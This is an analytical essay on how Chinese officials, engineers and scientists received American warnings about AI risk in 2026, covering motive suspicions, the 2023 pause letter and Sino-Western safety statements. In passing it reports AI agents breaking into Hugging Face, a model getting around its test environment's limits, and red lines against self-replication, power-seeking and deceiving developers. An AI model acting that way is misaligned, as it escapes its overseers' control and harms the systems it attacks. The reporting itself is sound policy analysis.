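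Fudan's own chronology weakens the suspicion raised by the three days between the filing and the report. Anthropic had been publishing reports on the misuse of its models since August 2025. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in early May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI improving itself by the end of 2028 at about 60%. When a company issues warnings this often, almost any filing date will fall close to one.

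On 15 September the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, fell 5.86%, with every company in it down. The DoNews column blamed the talk of slowing down, because chip companies' value depends on the expectation that developers will keep buying more computing power. Shares in some cybersecurity companies rose by more than 10%. If the executives wanted to sustain enthusiasm for American AI, as China Daily says, the initial market reaction went against them. Share prices are a limited test of that claim, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that day, and explanations of a single day's prices are often guesswork.

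### Liu Shengyu's blog post

The Hitler comparison made DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu known abroad, but most of his post, whose title translates roughly as "I Have No Choice but to Bury My Talent in Yesterday", is about what AI means for his own work. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that determines how fast a model runs on its chips. He expected that within six months or a year AI would write them as well as he could. He compared himself to a skilled knitter who loves a quiet afternoon's work by the window, until someone invents a machine that knits faster and better.

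He kept improving his kernels even though each improvement brought that day closer. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would end his career in the same way. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says he therefore has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

He complains that Anthropic and OpenAI would not share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, but he does not seem to think that they exaggerate what AI can do. SBS's *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"*, a South Korean news report, quotes a follow-up in which he wrote that AI would certainly keep getting stronger and that recursive self-improvement would come. Some of his supporters were more dismissive. According to ChinaTalk, commenters called Amodei's talk of major risks an alarmist dead horse.

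Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议*, reports that the post drew more than 100,000 reads on WeChat and topped Zhihu's trending list. Many readers took it as an attack. The news site Guancha, in *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络* (NetEase, 2026), quoted a comment that Chinese models had begun to hit back at Anthropic, through an engineer rather than a public relations department. Guancha connected the post with reports that Nvidia and Palantir were limiting their employees' use of Claude because Anthropic stored users' prompts for 30 days. Anthropic had said it needed the records to detect cyberattacks spread over hundreds of requests. Guancha treated the episode as a reason to distrust closed models.

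The DoNews column presented the post as a rebuttal of the American calls for a slowdown, and said a slowdown would protect the leaders and be suicide for those chasing them. Liu tried to correct such readings on the evening of 15 September. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, and that he had meant to say goodbye to the time when he wrote kernels by hand, not to stress how open DeepSeek was or how unlikable Anthropic was.

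The column also notes that Liu's ideals coincide with his employer's business model, since DeepSeek competes with closed models by giving its own away. It reports that Liu could not tell whether his ideals or the business interest drove him, and saw no need to. His admirers do not take this as proof that he is insincere, and the overlap between belief and interest at Anthropic is no better proof of insincerity.

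ChinaTalk contrasts Beijing's political analysts with Chinese engineers. The analysts, who look for the interests behind what Americans say, readily suspect a commercial motive. According to ChinaTalk, the engineers had assumed that their American colleagues shared their practical attitude to business, but are now starting to conclude that the Americans are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. If so, the engineers are angry because they no longer think the motive is just money.

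This is one observer's account, and Liu Shaoshan is an exception to it. He is a technologist who worked with Amodei, but when the Global Times asked him about the essay, he talked about valuations and barriers to entry.

### The same charge in the West

American critics had been saying much the same for months. Sam Altman of OpenAI described Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University's analysis of the pause proposal. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, argued that Anthropic was talking about risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source alternatives. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its current position. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, accused the company of "transparent self-interest".

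In its coverage of the September essay, the Global Times quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. It also cited The Atlantic's summary of the critics, some of whom saw an elaborate marketing pitch and others an attempt by established companies to keep newcomers out, and it pointed to an Associated Press report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing possible stock market listings.

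American critics also think the warnings serve the companies that make them, so a person can reach this view without a Chinese education or a distrust of Washington. But their agreement with Chinese critics supports the view less than it seems to, because the Chinese articles partly rely on the American ones.

Many of the American critics also have commercial interests. Altman competes with Anthropic, and in September he endorsed the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, said there was no scientific basis for the claim that AI will destroy humanity, according to DoNews. A commercial interest can lead an executive to deny a danger as easily as to announce one, depending on what the company sells.

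### What the commercial reading leaves unexplained

Commercial interest accounts for the remedies companies propose much more convincingly than it accounts for why people fear AI in the first place. It explains why a company with an expensive testing programme recommends compulsory testing, and why a company that sells access to closed models wants to stop others from copying them.

Some people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and China's minister of state security does not profit when Anthropic's share price rises. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, then wrote in a post with more than 150 million views that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. He said that executives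 usually tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. If he is right, the companies understate their fears in public, while Liu Shaoshan's account implies that they exaggerate them.

A sceptic could also suspect these people of seeking fame, research funding or a political career, but those are different motives and need their own evidence. Coxon can report what his colleagues believe, but his testimony does not show that they are right.

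Not every hostile critic attributes Anthropic's position to money. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, compares the company's views on China to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He finds in its policy papers an infallible faith in beliefs that nobody questions. A company with that kind of faith would issue the same warnings whether or not they helped its business.

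Yao and Guo of Fudan University write that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other, so a company may sincerely fear its technology and still prefer the remedies that suit it. This is the most plausible form of the commercial explanation for the warnings, and it is a reason to examine Anthropic's proposed rules closely without dismissing the danger they address.

Several of the Chinese critics who suspect a profit motive still accept that AI carries risks. In an interview with the Global Times, Liu Shaoshan described how companies profit from talking about long-term risks, but said the risks should be taken seriously. China Daily accused the American executives of seeking profit, then called for China and the United States to cooperate wherever neither can manage the consequences of AI alone. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy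 Trivium, says that China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

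## Doubts about the warnings that do not depend on motive

A listener can believe that Amodei is sincere and still think he is wrong. Some Chinese experts and executives trust the state to control AI, or consider Chinese models too weak to be dangerous yet. Others want to deal with ordinary harms first, and some observers think that fear of thinking machines is a Western habit. These doubts are fairly easy to isolate in reactions to an open letter of March 2023, because its signatories asked the same of every country and few Chinese commentators questioned their motives.

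### The pause letter of 2023

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Two state newspapers supported it. China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) argued that a suspension was the only way to keep such systems from becoming uncontrollable. Ten days later, Gong's column in Science and Technology Daily, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (2023), called the letter imperfect but right in spirit. OpenAI had said that developers might need to limit the growth of computing power "at some point", and Gong argued that this point had been reached.

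By 2026 both newspapers were accusing Anthropic of pursuing its own profit. They may have changed their minds about AI, but the proposals had changed too. The 2023 letter contained no measures against China, and a pause would have set OpenAI back more than any Chinese company, so some foreigners suspected the motives of its Chinese supporters. In *Halting AI*, an article on an Indian news site, Das (2023) pointed out that Chinese developers lacked the chips to outdo GPT-4 and suggested that they had an ulterior motive for wanting everyone to stop.

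Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter and explained why in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (沈, 2023, *对话曾毅*, "A Conversation with Zeng Yi"). He said that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively. He doubted that six months would be enough but thought it much better than no preparation. He also said that the models only appeared intelligent and could not truly understand emotion because they had no concept of "I".

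Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University was more alarmed. In the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, he said that people who expected decades of slow progress were wrong and that "we only have a couple of years". Another signatory told the newspaper that he disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for better coordination among the big companies.

The sceptics mostly made technical arguments. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University told Shen to picture intelligence as a sphere. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would be a pinprick on it, and large language models would cover the surface without coming near the core. Zhang Weiqiang works on AI governance at RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that tests AI for weaknesses. He said that nonsensical output from a model showed a technical defect and should not be mistaken for self-awareness.

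Others thought a pause impractical. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, judged in a 2023 commentary, *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发*, that the wider technology community would be very hard to persuade and that governments were unlikely to act quickly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, objected on strategic grounds. He considered not developing such models the biggest risk, according to Liu's *360 Security Group founder says it's too early to worry* (2023). Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause* reports that he also said a halt abroad would not hold up China's progress.

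Zeng's team collected opinions from 566 people across China in early April for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). People who opposed or doubted a pause said that the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, that development and governance could go together, that nobody could really stop, or that the models were overrated. Only one of the reasons the team listed, that calling for a pause was "just a show", came close to an accusation of bad faith.

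Technical and practical objections therefore seem to have far outnumbered suspicions of motive in April 2023, at least among people who spoke to the press or answered Zeng's team. Some of the technical objections now look weaker. Whether a model has a concept of "I" seemed important when people mostly used chatbots to produce text. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone having settled that question, and the answer matters little to an operator whose systems are under attack.

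### Trust in the state

Liang's second reason for calm was that governments had always managed to control new technologies. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, he told 沈, and kept making them safer for more than a century, later adding features such as airbags. He thought governments were responding to generative AI in good time. Italy's data protection authority had just barred ChatGPT, and the Cyberspace Administration of China had published draft rules that would make companies use reliable data, tell users what AI had generated, and take responsibility for any damage.

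This is a mild form of the argument from state control. In its stronger form, a government that can shut down any service and punish its owners has little to fear from a dangerous model, and China's government can do both more easily than most. A Reuters report, published in The Standard as *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, describes the general Chinese approach as treating advanced AI as powerful but manageable. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium expects the state to use its power if something goes badly wrong. On the Trivium China Podcast, she suggested that a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing open-weight models, and that Beijing would then close the door, as it did with COVID-19, before sharing what had happened.

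The argument is strong for reckless companies and criminals, who can be deterred, but weaker for loss of control. A threat of prison may make a developer more careful beforehand, but it has no effect on software that is already running elsewhere. Beijing also cannot recall an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it. Shutting out other countries after an accident might even make matters worse, because they would lose the information they needed to protect themselves.

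Liang himself described the difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it is in use, acting may be too late or too expensive. He believed people had escaped the dilemma many times by adjusting the rules as they went, but admitted that AI was moving unusually fast. That admission weakens the comparison with cars, whose makers had more than a hundred years to add safety features.

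### Models too weak to show the danger

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation for the lack of alarm in China. On 17 September 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might therefore see a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. According to The Standard, he suggested that Chinese companies might have to develop faster until they could feel the risks too. He added that China had to balance development against risk.

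According to *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise. The premise is plausible because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. But if American companies reach the dangerous level first, their reports give Chinese developers advance warning, and a developer who speeds up until he experiences the danger himself ignores that warning. Xu's premise is at least as good a reason to study the American reports as to build faster.

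Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment used to train advanced AI, so Xu's advice would bring his company more orders. But he said the same day that Huawei could not make enough of that equipment to meet Chinese demand, so he had little need to seek more.

The strongest reply to Xu is that Chinese models already misbehave. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Thorbecke cites a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the limits of its test environment during a cybersecurity trial. She also cites a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". These examples show that Chinese developers can study some of the relevant behaviour now, in their own systems, without first catching up with the United States, though they don't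 show that Chinese models could cause a catastrophe.

Some Chinese laboratories may have a further reason not to worry. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to the hard problems of alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and security. This works only if American researchers solve the problems in time and publish what they learn. If they fail, a follower a few months behind will soon run into the same problems.

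### Nearer harms first

In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranked the dangers of AI in an order that roughly fits his role. His top concern was that people would use deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" to destabilize society, followed by cyberattacks and the theft of sensitive information. The article does not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. But Schaefer thinks Chen did touch on some of the existential risks, so the omission may be weak evidence of what he fears.

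Economic policy adds to these doubts. The Carnegie Endowment observed in its 2025 study that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority was to promote innovation for growth. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, which is the idea behind the government's "AI+" plan to bring it into manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. An official carrying out that plan can measure a failure to get models into factories, but to him an uncontrollable model is still hypothetical.

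The basic argument is reasonable. Deepfakes already exist, governments have limited staff, and regulators who spend all their time on a remote disaster will neglect people who need help today. Some American critics similarly objected that the 2023 letter was too concerned with hypothetical risks.

But ranking risks by priority doesn't show how likely the lowest-ranked ones are. A government can rank fraud above loss of control because fraud is happening now, and still believe that loss of control would be far worse. It also has to prepare for the worse danger before it arrives, while it still looks hypothetical. Zeng was answering this argument when he claimed that large models can turn potential risks into real ones within weeks, and he was talking about models much weaker than those of 2026. The two lists of harms also overlap. An AI agent that could attack a power grid without instructions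 would belong under the cyberthreats that Chen ranked second, even if the underlying problem is loss of control.

### Apocalypse as a Western habit

The cultural explanation comes mainly from foreigners who study China. Jordan Schneider, the American founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West had been shaped by the science fiction of their youth and believed they were building the future they had read about. He called this "sort of a hot take". The stories he had in mind, such as those of Iain M. Banks, are about utopia. Sheehan, making a more careful version of the point, said that Americans have always judged each development in AI by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as human experts in every field) closer, while China's political leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind".

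Sheehan added that this does not make the safety advocates wrong. People can arrive at a true belief through novels, and readers who don't enjoy apocalyptic fiction may be slow to recognize a real catastrophe. Still, it is fair to ask whether someone who has expected a conclusion since adolescence would notice evidence against it.

The explanation doesn't describe well what Chinese people fear. In the 2023 survey, some supporters of a pause wrote that AI might enslave humanity or destroy the world. 沈's article, which listed the new risks of generative AI for readers in Shanghai, borrowed an ending from "The Mirror", a story by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin in which humanity dies out because it no longer makes mistakes. China has its own science fiction about the end of the world, and Chinese journalists use it much as Western journalists use theirs.

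The talk of culture may reflect a real disagreement about technology. Zilan Qian, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Silicon Valley tends to expect a rapid explosion of intelligence in software. If the Chinese scientists are right, people will have more time to notice and correct problems. Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AI it is equipped to build, since China has factories and the United States has chips. The disagreement may also be shrinking, because according to Thompson, Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help.

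### The incidents of summer 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face gave Chinese observers an actual incident to judge rather than a forecast. Thorbecke thinks the possibility of AI-driven job losses and attacks on infrastructure is making it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as an American obsession. Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and people with no technical training have been eager to try them. She argues that if agents are riskier than chatbots, China will probably have similar trouble eventually.

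Chinese state media repeated some of the warnings. On 10 September the Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, included their caveat that the threat was not yet imminent. The newspaper's editors were evidently willing to let readers hear the warning, though three days later they attacked what Amodei wanted to do about it.

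Regulators were working on the same kind of danger. Reuters reported in September that China was drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, along with safeguards against agents that evade controls or attack outside systems. Reuters does not say whether the American incidents prompted the standard, and officials may have begun work on it earlier. In a new version of its safety framework, published in Chinese and English, the government warned that AI's "self-accelerating trend" raised the question of whether it could exceed human control. Huawei, whose chairman doubted that Chinese developers could feel the risks, was also planning for some of them. It listed agent security among the crucial technologies for a world in which it expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035.

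### Accepting the risk but not the premise

These reactions fit Schaefer's view that China accepts that AI is risky but does not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argued that China's answer to the call for pacing looks dismissive only to people who overlook how much regulation Beijing is already planning.

The premise is common in Washington. Thompson often hears that America must slow down before it builds something uncontrollable, that it can slow down only if China does, and that China won't. A Chinese official can agree with the first claim and still resent the others, which make China responsible for what American companies do. The Trump administration blamed China in the same way when it refused to regulate and said that the United States could not risk slowing down while China did not.

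Trivium describes Beijing as rejecting "America's version" of AI risk, which suggests that China wants to define AI safety for itself. The publication of the new framework in English fits that claim, as does the Carnegie Endowment's judgement that the government backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, mainly to take part in global discussions. But a government could want a say in the definition without worrying much about catastrophe, and the Carnegie Endowment thought China's motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited, though its 2025 study predates the incidents at American laboratories. The rules China adopts are therefore better evidence than its wish to be heard for Schaefer's claim that it takes the risk seriously.

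If Schaefer is right, Americans who reply to Beijing with more proof that AI is dangerous are telling many of their listeners what they already believe. Proof is more useful against the doubts described earlier. Tests of Chinese models could show Xu that he can study the risks now, and an accident that officials failed to contain would be strong evidence against relying on the state.

Distrust is harder to answer with evidence, because the evidence often comes from the people under suspicion. Xu said that perhaps only the American companies knew how advanced their models were. If so, Chinese listeners have to take the companies' word for what they found in those models, and their opinion of the companies' motives starts to affect their opinion of the danger. They may also discount the Kimi K3 result because it came from an American firm. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with products to sell,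 so they have less reason to discount its warning about agents.

The two governments may not need to settle the question of motive before they work together. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation on pacing requires "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust. Each government would then have to believe that it is in danger itself, and evidence from its own laboratories could convince it even if it still suspected the other side.

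## Chinese scientists who share the warnings

Several of China's senior computer scientists were writing about the dangers of advanced AI years before Amodei called for a slowdown, and one started before Anthropic was founded. They think the danger is real regardless of who warns about it. But they disagree about what the danger is, and some have done much more about it than others.

### Where their concern came from

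In 2015 Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he expected such machines to work without stopping, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves recursively. He was hopeful about the outcome and thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people, but conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

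In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures against the risks of AGI. They attributed the risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI, appears to have been one of the six. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors argued in their 2021 paper that an AGI able to improve itself could quickly go far beyond human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

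Their countermeasures were much vaguer. *Logogram*, the newsletter that describes Huang's work, notes that they recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later call this extremely difficult and say that only copying a whole human brain would work. The paper shows that prominent Chinese scientists took the danger seriously in 2021 but had little idea how to deal with it. Gao told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility, which is consistent with expecting a catastrophe once it arrives.

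Huang signed the 2023 pause letter and has said he wants as much investment in responding to AI's risks as in developing it. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked "还要我们干什么?" ("What will be left for us to do?"). But in a mid-2025 interview he preferred speeding up defences to slowing AI down, saying that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp when they could build stronger shields. *Logogram* finds that his own academy produces little research on safety.

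Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped set up one of China's first AI research groups in 1978, worries more about AI's weaknesses than its strength. In a speech at Wuzhen in 2022, he said that experts had expected to lose control of robots only once machines approached human intelligence, but "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that nobody can fully explain or rely on the behaviour of neural networks, which is a looser sense of losing control than being unable to stop a machine. At the time, he dismissed the risk of people using AI to make weapons but considered deepfake fraud already a serious problem. He wanted laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用), and rigorous testing and supervision to prevent accidents (*wuyong*, 误用).

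If Zhang is right, Chinese developers do not have to wait for more powerful models to see the danger, as Huawei's Eric Xu suggested in 2026. Zhang's post at RealAI opens him to the same suspicion as Anthropic, that his warnings are advertising. However, he has made the same technical criticism of deep learning for years, and other researchers can check it.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says he has thought about AGI since 2016 but began discussing safety publicly only later. In July 2024, at his first public appearance as director, he called for an urgent rebalancing of research towards safety. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Because the two have no common unit, the law is more a slogan than a rule a laboratory could follow.

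Zhou's laboratory has nevertheless done much of the work he calls for. It and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, wrote a framework for managing severe risks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's founder Brian Tse, also lists a follow-up report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. SafeWork-R1 belongs to a line of research that Zhou presents as making AI safe from the start. *Logogram* gives it less credit because the laboratory seems to have trained it much like other leading models.

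Andrew Yao (姚期智) is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist and has the closest ties to Western ones. He spent 30 years at leading American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Sheehan dates Yao's first public remarks on AI safety to about 2020 and says they became more frequent and urgent in 2023. In October of that year, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper in which they warned of "a large-scale loss of life" and the possible extinction of humanity, and called on the big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

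Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, was another co-author. In September 2021, a committee he chaired at the science ministry had already issued a set of ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Huang and Zhang Bo are the most likely to have reached their views through their own research. Yao and Xue made their strongest statements jointly with Western scientists, but both had raised the subject earlier. Researchers in this field read each other's papers, so their own conclusions can't be cleanly separated from Western influence. Huang ended his 2015 article with a line from Alan Turing, translated into classical Chinese, and Zhou based his classification of safety techniques on the work of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist.

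### The joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University, and another Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, as well as the American AI executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The statement did not commit signatories to any particular action, which helps explain why company executives signed it alongside scientists who wanted to restrain them.

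The scientists asked for more at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four of them: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. The "Oxford" meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house outside the city. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, names Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and an "H. Zhang", presumably Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI, among the co-authors of that meeting's statement. That would match Sheehan's count of Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists.

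At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about any of these. Xue and Zhang Hongjiang helped draft the statement, according to ChinaTalk. The signatories included Yao, Hinton and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu.

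Zhang Peng signed even though he runs Zhipu, a company that the red lines would restrict. By November 2026, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That would not necessarily break the promise, since Zhipu's staff could approve each step. But the wording agreed in Beijing leaves much to the approver's judgment, and an employee of the company has an obvious reason to approve.

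The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wrote that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. The summary in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls on governments to support safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and pay attention to research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says an international body might eventually set common standards, which countries could enforce on one another through incentives and penalties, such as denying market access to those that did not comply.

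Chinese critics of Amodei object to being shut out of markets and technology, and the Venice proposal could lead to similar exclusion. But the penalty would depend on what a developer does, so an American company could incur it as easily as a Chinese one. Yao signed the Venice statement and the earlier ones from Oxford and Beijing, according to the roster in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In July 2025, he and Hinton met again in Shanghai, where the participants addressed the risk that advanced AI would not do what people want and called for more international cooperation.

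Some ideas may also have travelled from China to the West. Two months before the Venice meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report describing AI safety as a "global public good", meaning that governments should fund safety research and share the results widely. The Venice statement has the same phrase in its title. The two groups may have drawn on a common source, but the phrase was in use in Shanghai before Western scientists signed the statement.

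The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, went much further in an October 2025 statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task) until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement. The prohibition would apply equally to China and the United States, so the two scientists were asking their own country to give up as much as its rival.

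Some of these signatures are better evidence of what the signers believe than others. Xi Jinping's governance initiative of October 2023 included a call to keep AI under human control, so a Chinese scientist who said the same afterward was repeating official policy. Huang and Gao wrote their paper two years before the initiative, and Zhang Bo gave his speech at Wuzhen a year before it. Signatures on the 2025 prohibition are informative because Chinese leaders were urging the country to catch up with the United States and had never proposed such a ban. *Logogram* argues that experts are more likely to be speaking for the sake of their image when their interest is recent and they have contributed little. By 2025, Yao had been speaking about the subject for about five years.

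### Scientists, companies and governments

Chinese scientists can accept a warning from Hinton or Bengio without trusting Anthropic. Most of the measures these scientists have endorsed would restrain AI companies by requiring them to spend more of their research budgets on safety and satisfy the authorities before releasing a model. The scientists would not have needed to ask for these measures if they trusted Western executives to handle the danger.

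The joint statements contain no accusation that Western companies or governments are exploiting the danger, but Western co-signers would probably not have agreed to one. Evidence of what the Chinese signatories think of American motives has to come from what they and their colleagues say elsewhere. Xue, who signed a paper warning of human extinction, directs the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian is vice dean. Xiao suspects Amodei of a commercial motive, a view that is compatible with Xue's warning.

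Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's security centre. The Carnegie Endowment names her among the influential experts to whom China's AI safety association gives a formal platform. On a panel with Bengio shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she thanked him for his international report on AI safety and joked about its length. She complained that relations between China and the United States were worsening as the technology advanced, which made it harder to manage the risks together. She also argued that open models are safer because outsiders can find their faults, and said that the American giants' lack of transparency made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models too.

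Fu's complaint makes sense only if AI poses risks that need managing. She sees American policy as getting in the way of that work, whereas the Global Times treats safety as an excuse for the policy. A suspicious American could still think she is invoking safety to get the chip controls lifted.

It was also a safe position for a former diplomat to take, because the leadership holds it too. Xi told an AI conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reads the second remark as indirect criticism of the chip controls. Fu's remarks in Paris therefore do not reveal whether she would put safety or opposition to the controls first if a useful safety agreement left the controls in place.

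An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre she founded, is more critical of how people in the West talk about AI. It argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes its companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Other Chinese critics have a similar commercial suspicion of Anthropic, but the article applies the same reasoning to Europe and China, so it gives no grounds for dismissing only the American warnings. According to the article, talking about ethics and trustworthiness lets Europe extend its expertise in regulating data, and China's message that AI safety is a global public good challenges Western dominance.

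Suspicion of this kind may not have been widespread among AI researchers until recently. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that people in Chinese AI circles feared the United States less than Americans feared China. That was before the disputes of 2026 turned DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu and many of his readers against Anthropic.

### A small group with access to the state

A sceptic could object that the same few people keep signing these statements. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng have each signed several, and many of the Chinese scientists who worry about advanced AI have spent years abroad. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, and Zhang Hongjiang joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995. Even Zhang Bo, whose reasons owe the least to Western colleagues, spent two years at the University of Illinois. Western journalists meet such scientists at conferences and can interview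 them in English, so these scientists may be more prominent in Western accounts than in Chinese debate.

Concordia AI found about 31 groups in China that had published at least a few papers on AI safety, a small number for a country with so many AI researchers. Sheehan noted in 2024 that most of the work came from universities, and that China's leading AI companies had published little compared with American ones. Some engineers at the Chinese companies told Mint in September 2026 that the technology was too immature for an existential threat to be more than a distant concern. Zilan Qian added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as American researchers.

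In June 2026 the American magazine WIRED reported on researchers' fears of an AI accident. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), experts told the magazine that competition without cooperation carried potentially catastrophic cybersecurity risks for both China and the United States. A scientist at MIT said that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Yet Angus, in *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same report as evidence that Chinese researchers increasingly fear such a moment. He quotes one of them comparing the race to driving ever faster along a narrowing road in thickening fog.

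The comparison is vivid, but Angus campaigns against the AI industry, quotes it second-hand, and does not identify the researcher. If the remark came from an engineer at a company such as DeepSeek or Zhipu, the concern has spread beyond the usual signatories, but WIRED found nothing new if it came from a scientist who attends the Dialogues.

The objection applies to some members of the group more than others. *Logogram* chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo partly because they had received less Western media attention than some of their colleagues. The state may also find the group's members useful partly because of their international experience. The safety association that gave Fu a platform represents China abroad, so it needs people foreigners already know.

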